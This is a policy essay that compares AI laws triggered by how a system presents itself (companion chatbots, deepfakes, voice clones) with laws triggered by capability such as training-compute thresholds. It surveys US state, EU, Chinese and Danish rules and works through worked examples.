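# Regulating AI by Outward Presentation or by Underlying Capability

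## What can make an AI law apply to a system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) law can apply to a system because of how the system appears to people or because of what it can do. For example, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of humanlike AI, reports that California requires a clear notice whenever someone could mistake a companion chatbot (one that keeps up a humanlike relationship with its user) for a human. Other laws apply based on capability. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, says that three US states and the European Union (EU) have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. A product can fall under both kinds of law or neither.

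A law's legal trigger is the fact that makes it apply. This may be a fact about a system, the company that makes it, or what someone does with it. *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard's study of how law copes with new technology, describes lawmakers as choosing which "artifacts, actors, or activities" a rule governs. For example, a rule for a park could forbid AK-47s, all guns, all weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. A broader rule is more likely to cover a weapon that nobody had thought of, but it is harder for visitors to know what it forbids.

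### Why legislators use proxies

Legislators usually want to prevent something that officials can't measure directly, or can measure only after the damage is done. So they write the law around a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they want to prevent. Speed limits, for example, are meant to prevent dangerous driving, but the trigger is exceeding the posted speed.

Montana once had a speed law with no numeric limit, which told drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. According to *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), a highway patrol officer followed Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles in March 1996 and ticketed him for driving at a steady 85 miles per hour on a dry road with almost no traffic. The officer thought 85 was unsafe there but gave no opinion on what speed would have been safe. The state's attorney general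 could not name a safe speed either, and told the judges that the answer would ultimately depend on an officer's discretion. At the time, Montana had about 190 officers on the road. The Montana Supreme Court struck down the rule as unconstitutionally vague, because drivers could not tell what was lawful and because the legislature had left a basic policy decision to individual officers and juries. By the next year the state had a limit of 75 on its interstates, according to the *Deseret News* article *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*. The Montana Code Annotated (2023) sets the limit at 80 outside the larger urban areas.

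Driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 75 or 80 miles per hour. Legislators chose one limit and later the other, and each gave drivers a number they could check on the dashboard. The court also expressly left room for prosecutions under Montana's reckless-driving and careless-driving statutes, which set no numerical limit and cover people who lose control of a car or endanger others. A rule that targets harm directly can work well enough once harm or an obvious near miss has occurred, but a proxy such as a speed limit is useful before that point.

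Some proxies measure something much closer to the harm than others do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. One of its examples from outside AI is the US limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which directly restricts the amount of poison. Another is the $250 billion in assets above which US law treats a bank as "systemically important". That threshold measures only the bank's size, while the concern is the harm its failure would do to others.

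In their account, no threshold fits perfectly, partly because most risks rise gradually while a threshold applies at a single point. Legislators also end up regulating what they can measure, even where that captures only part of the risk.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A law's trigger can be over-inclusive, covering cases that do not pose the risk the law is aimed at, or under-inclusive, failing to cover cases that do. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is both, because it forbids a careful driver from doing 60 on an empty road but allows a driver to do 50 in thick fog.

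*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the standard philosophical account of rules. When a legislature sets the minimum driving age at sixteen, it generalizes about age and responsibility, knowing that some younger people would drive responsibly and some older people will not. Schauer does not treat these errors as bad drafting, because on his view a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow the generalization even where it gives the wrong answer. If an officer could waive the speed limit for every driver who seemed safe, the limit would become a rule of thumb, and drivers would have to guess what speed was legal, as they did in Montana. Any rule will be somewhat over-inclusive and under-inclusive, so the useful comparison is between one trigger's errors and another's.

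The two errors may not be equally easy to repair. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. An official seems to need little authority to let in a well-behaved guide dog, but more to keep out bears and pigs, because nobody has enacted a rule against them. He adds that this impression depends on worrying more about officials using power wrongly than about their wrongly failing to use it. Still, the point applies fairly well to AI law. A regulator can often exempt a harmless system that falls within a statute, or leave it alone, but a harmful system outside the statute stays outside until the legislature acts, unless the statute allows someone to extend it.

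An AI law can miss systems it should cover or cover systems it shouldn't. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a law based on computing power could leave out bots that spread misinformation, which need little of it, and include climate models, which need a great deal. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out in *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* that a definition of "bot" based on automation alone would have covered vacation responders, scheduled tweets and the voice-to-text programs that some disabled people rely on when using Twitter.

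### Presentation triggers and capability triggers

A presentation trigger depends on how a system or its output appears to people, such as whether it has a humanlike voice or manner or shows a realistic likeness of somebody's face. An early American example is California's S.B. 1001, signed in 2018, which forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law exempts anyone who discloses the bot. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment on the statute in the *Houston Law Review*, describes it as defining a bot by "its outward appearance" and, implicitly, its purpose, whatever the nature of the software.

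S.B. 1001 depends only partly on how a bot appears. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions are substantially not the work of a person, so the definition concerns who or what runs the account. Appearance also matters, because accounts usually carry a name, a picture and a short biography, and because the statute requires an intent to mislead. The sophistication of the software makes no difference. *I Smell a Bot* recalls ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum developed between 1964 and 1966, which held conversations by matching the user's words against scripted patterns. The statute could apply to someone who uses a bot as simple as ELIZA.

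A capability trigger applies a law to a system based on what its model can do. Legislators can require tests of the ability that worries them, or they can estimate ability through a proxy. So far the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that more compute goes with lower prediction error, which tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and that a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong objective. Each link is a correlation, some of them weak, and compute indicates danger only indirectly, through ability. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

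A product's appearance and its abilities also tend to come from different parts of it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses "model" to mean only the trained parameters and their architecture. A name, a voice, an avatar and a chat window usually belong to the system built around the model. Ability comes mainly from the model, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, argues that a growing share comes from the surrounding software and the computing power available when the system runs. Different companies often make the model and the system around it. One firm may then have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, while another has to give a regulator an assessment of what the model could do if misused. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* warns that when a statute blurs the boundary between model and system, duties can fall on the wrong party or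 on nobody.

Because a developer can put almost any face on almost any model, appearance and ability vary independently. Four invented systems fill out the possibilities.

| | Modest general ability | High general ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Seems human, or imitates a real person** | A small voice-cloning tool | A companion app built on a leading model |
| **Does not seem human** | A credit-scoring model | A coding agent with no persona |

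The column headings refer to "general ability", which the voice-cloning tool lacks even though it may be excellent at its one task. It runs on a laptop and can copy a daughter's voice well enough to fool her father, but it cannot write a program or explain a chemical reaction. A presentation trigger therefore applies to it, but a general-capability trigger does not.

A coding agent works through difficult software for hours and could perhaps find the security holes in it. But people see only a list of changed files and would not mistake the agent for a human, so a law about humanlike appearance would not apply to it.

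The companion app has a name, a face and a memory of past conversations, and it runs on a model that could also do the coding agent's job. Real products may already fit this description. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of AI companion apps, concludes that the EU's AI Act requires such services to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and that their underlying models may also fall into the Act's class of models posing systemic risk.

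Neither kind of trigger covers the credit-scoring model, which takes in a payment history and returns a number, though that number can keep someone from getting a home. Legislators cover systems like this based on their use, by making the law apply when a lender relies on one to decide on a loan. They can also make a law depend on the company, as California does by applying its strictest rules on advanced models only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

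### Four tests for a trigger

Heim and Koessler list what a regulator should want from a metric, as do Bommasani and colleagues. Both lists concern thresholds for AI models, but much of their content applies just as well to a trigger based on appearance. Together with the problem of misfit, they suggest four tests.

One way to judge a trigger is by how closely it tracks the harm legislators want to prevent, so the same trigger can suit one law and not another. Humanlike appearance is close to being the harm itself when the concern is that people mistake a machine for a person. It is nearly useless as a guide when the concern is help with building a weapon, and a test of the model's knowledge tracks that harm much more closely. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start from a law's purpose and choose the threshold to match.

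A second test is whether anyone can know that the trigger applies before the harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues call this determination time. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists, and its effect on the public only after release. A law cannot sensibly require care during training from a company that learns it is covered a year after launch. A developer chooses humanlike design, and so knows about it, before release. But the likeness in a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording of a real person, appears only when a user makes it. Bommasani and colleagues also cite experience in New York to warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, very many may conclude that it does not.

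A trigger is also weaker if people can avoid it and still cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues give the example of European rules on genetically modified crops, which singled out one laboratory technique. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and got commercially useful crops that fell outside the rules but possibly carried equal or greater risks. Training compute is harder to evade, Heim and Koessler argue, because a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods ends up with a weaker model. A developer could more easily adjust a score on a particular benchmark. Better methods do lower the compute that a given ability requires, but they regard that as technical progress, not evasion. When a law applies because of how a system presents itself, legislators sometimes want companies to change the product to escape it.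 A company that drops a chatbot's human name and says plainly that it is software no longer meets the trigger, and has also removed much of the deception.

The last test of a trigger is how much it burdens those it wrongly covers. A company that can afford to train a very large model can probably tolerate filing an unnecessary report to a regulator, and Heim and Koessler count sparing smaller developers as an advantage of compute triggers. Mistakes about appearance can burden people with far fewer resources. One version of S.B. 1001 would have made online platforms decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove an account that users had reported as a bot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that platforms would have to guess from clues such as internet addresses and typing rhythm, which a determined bot operator can fake. The people mistaken for bots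 would tend to be those who use privacy tools or who dictate their posts because they have trouble typing.

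## Which chatbots must say they are AI or limit humanlike behaviour?

### Three arguments against humanlike machines

Proposals for laws against machines passing as people predate the chatbots that such laws now cover. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2015) proposed that every autonomous system should be designed so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and that it should identify itself at the start of each interaction. The name comes from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any motor vehicle. Walsh concedes that the act restricted cars more than safety required and that the railways profited from it, but he wants to keep its principle that the public deserves a warning about a new technology until society has adjusted.

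Walsh mainly worried that people would make mistakes, such as obeying a machine that impersonates someone they trust, expecting it to have human abilities it lacks, or falling in love with it. When he asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status. Asked whether it was human, it called itself an assistant. He thought this fooled few adults, but he was less sure about his five-year-old daughter, who had a doll that answered questions through Siri. He accepted that his rule would have drawbacks, since some interactive fiction is more engaging when the machine seems human, and robots that pass as people might make better companions for the elderly. He also thought society might repeal the rule once AI systems became normal, though most legislators have acted only after chatbots became normal.

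Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, urged governments to outlaw AI systems that pass for human in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He called these systems "counterfeit people" and wanted to ban both making them and passing them along, as governments do with counterfeit money. He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of voters, and that fake people let whoever controls them capture voters' attention and play on their fears. Voters who can no longer tell who is real may also stop paying attention altogether. Dennett wanted a watermark like the pattern that protects banknotes, devices that interrupt fakes with a warning, and "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables the watermark.

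Some readers of Daily Nous objected that Dennett had spent his career arguing that a system has beliefs if treating it as though it does helps predict its behaviour, which seems to leave him little ground for calling a convincing machine counterfeit. Another reader answered that a machine might have beliefs without being a person, and that a law could stop it from posing as a person whether or not it has beliefs. That reply seems right, because a law against impersonation does not depend on a theory of mind. Three years later, when convincing fake video had become cheap to make, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus renewed Dennett's call in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*.

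Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, is more concerned about people who already know they are using AI. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argues that companies will soon be able to build "seemingly conscious AI", which has no inner experience but imitates consciousness so well that its claims sound like a person's own. Its features would include fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims to have feelings, and apparent wishes and goals. Because people readily attribute minds to things that remember and talk, he expects that many would believe such a system was conscious and some would campaign for its legal rights. A developer could build one without expensive training, using paid access to an existing model, written instructions and ordinary code, so a law based on training compute would not distinguish it from a plain assistant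 running on the same model.

Suleyman wants companies to stop encouraging the idea that their systems are conscious, and to build in moments that break the illusion, "perhaps by law". In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he adds that AI should not claim to suffer or to feel guilt or jealousy.

In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) extends the argument to training. He criticises Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain. Anthropic's position, which he quotes, is that the question is "live enough to warrant caution". He argues that when Claude then expresses uncertainty about itself, it is repeating its training and provides no evidence of an inner life. He also fears that people could not control a powerful system that believed it had rights. His point about training is good, but it applies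 equally to his own proposal, because if a company trained a model to deny having feelings, the denial would be no better as evidence.

A notice that a chatbot is AI deals with much of what Walsh feared, because people who read it know what they are talking to. It does little about Suleyman's concern, which a law can address only by limiting how a chatbot talks. Legislators have tried both notices and limits of this kind.

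### Deception in California, disclosure in Europe

California's 2019 bot law, S.B. 1001, is close to an ordinary fraud rule. It applies only to bots used with intent to mislead people in sales or elections, so it misses most of what worries people about companion chatbots. If a lonely man spends months confiding in a chatbot he believes is a woman, for example, the law doesn't protect him unless somebody is deceiving him to sell him something or win his vote.

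Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, regardless of purpose or bad intent. The provider, usually the company that markets the system under its own name, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) notes that the article took effect on August 2, 2026, even though penalties under the act's rules on high-risk AI are on hold.

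Article 50(1) applies whether or not a system seems human. Appearance matters for one of its two exceptions, which lets the provider skip the notice if it is already obvious that the system is AI. The other exception covers systems authorized by law to detect or prosecute crime, but not those the public uses to report crimes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how officials should interpret these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes them as meant to shape how national authorities enforce it.

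The Commission reads the "obvious" exception narrowly. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the use of AI must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and a provider cannot rely on the public's general awareness that chatbots exist. A notice placed only in the terms and conditions or a general banner about a website's use of AI is not enough. Calling the system an "assistant" is also insufficient, so Siri's answer to Walsh in 2015 would fail.

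California's bot law misses many chatbots that people might want it to cover, while the EU's Article 50(1) covers almost anything that converses. This broad coverage is easy to tolerate because the duty is light. A company with a harmless recipe bot, for example, only has to add a line of text, though users may not act differently after reading it.

### Relationship or conversation: the twelve state laws

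American states are now regulating chatbots that people grow attached to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Twelve states had passed laws by September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

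All twelve require companies to disclose clearly that the user is talking to AI, and to have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Some states require one notice at the start, and others require reminders during long conversations. Washington requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only with minors. These bans don't cover the case Suleyman describes, in which a chatbot claims to be a conscious machine rather than a human.

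The states disagree most about which chatbots to cover. Seven limit their laws to chatbots that have humanlike features and can keep up a relationship over multiple interactions. The other five (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" by text, audio or video, as Tobey and colleagues report.

A chatbot that talks warmly but forgets everything when the user closes the window still simulates human conversation, so the five broad laws apply to it unless an exemption does. A relationship definition probably doesn't cover it, because it can't carry a relationship from one day to the next. In the seven states, a company may therefore be able to escape the law by removing memory. Legislators might welcome that up to a point, because users would find it harder to get attached to a chatbot that doesn't remember them. But someone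 in crisis can talk to a chatbot for six hours in a single night, and the danger of that conversation doesn't depend on whether the chatbot remembers the day before.

Relationship definitions also differ in small but important wording. New York's law of November 2025 covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship. According to The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, such a system retains data from earlier conversations, asks unsolicited questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers a system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across interactions.

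The word "capable" makes California's definition considerably wider. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that a system need not be designed for companionship to qualify. It only has to be able to recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to, so they expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Connecticut also uses the phrase "capable of", but to decide which chatbots a company may offer to minors.

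### Stricter rules for children in California and New York

California and New York each passed a second law in the fall of 2026, but they took different approaches. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, keeps the state's existing definition and adds duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with most of the new duties starting on July 1.

Under SB 1119, companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong contrast this with the many state laws that protect minors only once the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Companies that admit children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new chatbot, publish a child safety policy, undergo independent audits and give parents controls. They must also turn off memory across conversations by default.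 A company that identifies and excludes minors is exempt from nearly all of these requirements, but it must still check ages and publish how it does so.

New York changed the definition in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, and that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies the term "covered AI companion" to any generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A system can meet that definition without seeming human, remembering anything or forming a relationship, so the term covers nearly every modern chatbot, not only companions.

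Humanlike manner matters instead to what the chatbot may do. The act lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors, and seven of them concern how the chatbot presents itself or relates to the user. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions;
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure;
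- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- ask unsolicited questions about the user's emotions;
- use personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
- deceive the user about its mechanical, non-sentient nature.

An eighth item lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The remaining four would be dangerous from any source, even one that sounded robotic: promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug use; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safeguards; and producing sexually explicit material.

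The act defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under eighteen, but a company cannot avoid the age rule by not asking. It may provide the listed features only if it has also used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, and a user's own claim to be an adult does not count. Adults therefore have to pass an age check before a chatbot may flatter them or give an opinion on a poem they wrote. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

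In an interview for LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum describes California's approach as a governance framework and New York's as a set of categorical prohibitions. Much of the work of complying in California is assessment, documentation and audit. In New York, a company can keep perfect records and still break the law if its chatbot makes one prohibited statement to a minor.

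### China's test of continuous emotional interaction

China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that both simulate a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication, and provide continuous emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support.

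A draft from December 2025 covered almost any service that combined humanlike features with emotional interaction. The final text also requires the interaction to be continuous, and it excludes customer service, knowledge question-and-answer, work assistants, education and scientific research. The list of exclusions ends, in translation, with "other services that do not involve continuous emotional interaction", which suggests that a work assistant is exempt only if it avoids such interaction. Chinese regulators will have to decide how much comfort a work assistant can offer before the rules apply to it.

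The measures forbid companies to provide minors with virtual intimate relationships, such as a virtual parent or partner, even if the child's parents consent. Children under fourteen need a guardian's consent to use other humanlike services. Geopolitechs calls the ban perhaps the firmest prohibition in the document, since it rules out a type of product where the draft had relied on consent and warnings. Regulators dropped a proposed ban on virtual relatives for the elderly, and the final text encourages companionship services for them.

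Companies must tell users of every age that they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of dependence or addiction, the company must repeat the message conspicuously, for example in a pop-up window. After two hours of continuous use, it must also remind the user to watch the time, a measure meant for people who know they are talking to AI but have trouble stopping. Companies may not induce emotional dependence in users of any age or aim to replace their social lives. Services with a large number of users must also carry out a security assessment.

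### One assistant under seven definitions

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose assistant with a plain name and no face. On Monday a woman asks it to improve a letter to her employer and mentions that her father is in the hospital. On Thursday she comes back with a spreadsheet, and the assistant says it is sorry about her father and asks how she is coping before it fixes her formulas.

| Law | Does it apply? | What decides it |
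|---|---|---|
| California's 2019 bot law | No | Nobody is using the assistant to deceive a buyer or a voter |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | It interacts directly with people |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Yes, unless an exemption fits | It simulates human conversation |
| California's SB 243 and SB 1119 | Probably | It remembers her and can meet social needs |
| New York's 2025 law | Uncertain | It asked about her feelings unprompted, but its maker may not have designed it to simulate a relationship |
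| New York's October 2026 law | Yes | It gives ongoing, adaptive responses on any topic |
| China's measures | Probably not | The sympathy is incidental to office work |

The assistant's memory and sympathy don't affect whether Article 50(1), the five broad state laws or New York's newer law applies. Without memory, there would be a good argument that the assistant falls outside California's companion laws. Making it less sympathetic would help less, because the California test concerns what the system can do, and a user could still ask it to be a friend. Under New York's 2025 law, the argument that the assistant isn't covered would be much stronger if it responded kindly when the woman raised the subject but never raised it itself.

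If she is sixteen and lives in New York, Thursday's greeting is a problem under the newer law because the assistant used a personal matter from an earlier session and asked about her emotions without being prompted. Saying that it was sorry might also suggest that it experiences human emotions, although a court might decide otherwise because people write "sorry" in business emails without feeling much. The company could send the same message to her mother after checking the mother's age.

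China's rules are the hardest to apply here. A few kind words before work on a spreadsheet don't look like continuous emotional interaction. But if the woman came back every night for a month to talk about her father, the assistant would be providing continuous emotional support, even though the product hadn't changed. Its legal status could then depend on how one customer used it.

### Do the definitions reach too far?

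The main complaint about these laws is that they cover ordinary assistants. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, opposed an earlier version of the state's bill whose definition also relied on ongoing, adaptive responses. It argued that this wording covers homework tutors, language-learning apps, coding assistants and shopping assistants, none of which pose the dangers of a companion. That version also let injured users sue and banned first-person pronouns, so a shopping assistant could not have said "I found three options." Legislators dropped both provisions but kept the broad definition.

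The laws address the complaint about breadth with exemptions. Tobey and colleagues found that every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions. California exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, and SB 1119 adds chatbots that colleges provide solely for education or that employers provide to their staff. New York exempts chatbots for customer service and tools for efficiency, research or technical help, but under the New York State Senate's text, both must be unable to respond on other topics. Systems for a business's internal use are exempt without that condition.

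These exemptions work reasonably well for an airline's rebooking bot but do not help a general-purpose assistant, which is meant to respond on many topics. A company could sell a separate homework version that refuses to discuss anything else, but it would have to keep refusing even when a teenager repeatedly tried to change the subject.

Supporters intend the bill to cover general assistants. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet backing an earlier version of the bill, describes its purpose as regulating "advanced chatbots used by children". The Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, defended the bill by citing the case of Adam Raine, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Raine's family alleges that the teenager died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT, a general-purpose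 assistant. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A law limited to products sold as companions would not cover many of those conversations.

That is a good reason to cover general assistants, but it does not justify every restriction on them. A suicide protocol puts little burden on a homework tutor and might save a life. The twelve-hour limit on personal information is harder to defend for a tutor. If a student tells a reading tutor on Monday that they have dyslexia, the New York text seems to forbid the tutor from using that fact on Tuesday unless it qualifies for an exemption. The act has no exemption specifically for education. China excludes education and learning services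 that involve no continuous emotional interaction.

Several of New York's terms are also broad or undefined, Gluck told the Associated Press, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The Business Council gave the example of a tutor that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." That could count as a personal opinion, and also as flattery if the answer was mediocre. The attorney general can write clarifying rules. In the meantime, companies have until January 1 to decide what their tutors may say.

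## What do deepfake and impersonation laws cover?

Deepfake and impersonation laws govern what a system produces, such as a picture or recording that people can keep copying for years, while chatbot laws govern how a system behaves in conversation. Deepfake and impersonation laws apply regardless of how the software itself presents. A picture that puts a classmate's face on a nude body meets a presentation trigger even if it came from a plain image generator that nobody would mistake for a person.

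Deepfake and impersonation laws can require that the output seem real, that it show an identifiable person, that this person did not consent, and that someone intended or caused harm. Each added requirement excludes some harmless content but gives a victim or prosecutor one more thing to prove. The laws can place duties on the person who made the fake, the person who shared it, the platform that hosts it, or the company that supplied the software.

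| Rule | Must it seem real? | Must it show a real person? | Whose consent matters? | Harm or intent? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, crimes | Yes, for fakes | Yes | The person shown | Yes | Whoever publishes it |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal | No express test | Yes | The person shown | No | The platform |
| US robocall ruling (2024) | No | No | The person called | No | The caller |
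| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | It must be recognizable | Yes | The person imitated | Knowledge that the use is unauthorized | The publisher, and makers of some tools |
| Denmark's draft law | Yes | Yes | The person imitated | Only to override the satire exception | The publisher, and the platform after a notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | No | No | Nobody's | No | The generator's provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), deepfakes | Yes | No, a real place or event is enough | Nobody's | No | The professional user |
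| China's labelling rules | Only for some visible labels | No | Nobody's | No | The provider, the platform and the uploader |

### Intimate images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images, whether real or "digital forgeries", and requires platforms to remove them. A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with technology, and that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic one. The definition mentions AI but also includes any other software, so it covers forgeries made in Photoshop without AI.

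This test excludes cartoons and clumsy cut-and-paste images. A convincing fake with "made with AI" printed across it is harder to classify, because the publisher could argue that the caption lets any reasonable viewer tell it from a real photograph. That would be a good defence under a law against deception, but a poor one when the harm is that a girl's whole school has seen her face on a naked body.

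If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

- the defendant published the forgery knowingly and without that person's consent;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended harm, or the publication caused it.

When the victim is an adult, the harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. When the victim is a minor, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum prison term is two years for offences against adults and three for offences against minors. Threatening to publish is also a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* counts seven offences in all.

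The offences for real and forged images of adults are nearly identical. For a real image, prosecutors must show that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when somebody took or obtained it. That test would make little sense for a forgery, because the event it shows never happened, so Congress instead made the test whether the person consented to publication. Agreeing to have an image made does not count as consent to publish it.

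The Take It Down Act makes it an offence to publish a forgery or threaten to publish one, but not to make one. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the law as criminalizing creation too, but the text of the act does not. A student who makes fake nudes of classmates and keeps them on his phone does not break this law, although other laws may apply, especially if the classmates are minors.

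The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. A person shown in an intimate image, or someone acting for them, can send the platform a signed request that says where the image is and that the person shown did not consent to its publication. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty covers sites and apps that mainly carry users' own content and those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. It does not cover email or broadband providers.

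As Eric Goldman's blog points out, the removal duty may cover more content than the criminal provisions. The removal section has no exception for matters of public concern and does not require harm. If a senator sent an explicit photograph to an employee and a journalist posted it as evidence of harassment, the journalist would have a good defence to a criminal charge, but the senator could still demand removal. Platforms also have an incentive to comply, because the act protects them from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful.

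The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. By May 20 it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a reporting site if a platform hasn't acted after 48 hours.

### Cloned voices

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the presidential primary two days later. The following month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act already prohibited most calls using an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient had agreed to them.

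The ruling covers synthetic voices whether or not they sound realistic or imitate anyone. Biden's permission would have made no difference, because only the voter's consent matters.

The FCC penalized the New Hampshire calls under other rules. It fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind them, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle claims that it had vouched for the false number. State prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. That month the US Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 act, so a judge could now disagree with the FCC's ruling on AI voices.

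Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people whose voices are copied. It extended the state's existing rights over names, photographs and likenesses to voices, including simulated voices that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person. That person can sue anyone who makes the voice available to the public knowing they don't have permission.

People can also sue a company that distributes software whose primary purpose or function is to produce such imitations without authorization. Few other laws of this kind apply to toolmakers. But the "primary purpose" condition probably leaves out a general voice generator that most customers use to narrate their own videos, even if some use it to clone singers.

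### Denmark's right against imitation

The Danish government's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would prohibit making available to the public, without consent, a realistic digital imitation of anyone's physical characteristics, such as their face or voice. This would apply whether or not the imitation is sexual or anyone makes money from it, and the victim would not have to prove harm or intent. Protection would last for 50 years after the person's death and would extend to foreigners. The remedies are civil, including court orders for removal, because this right is not on the draft's list of provisions that carry fines.

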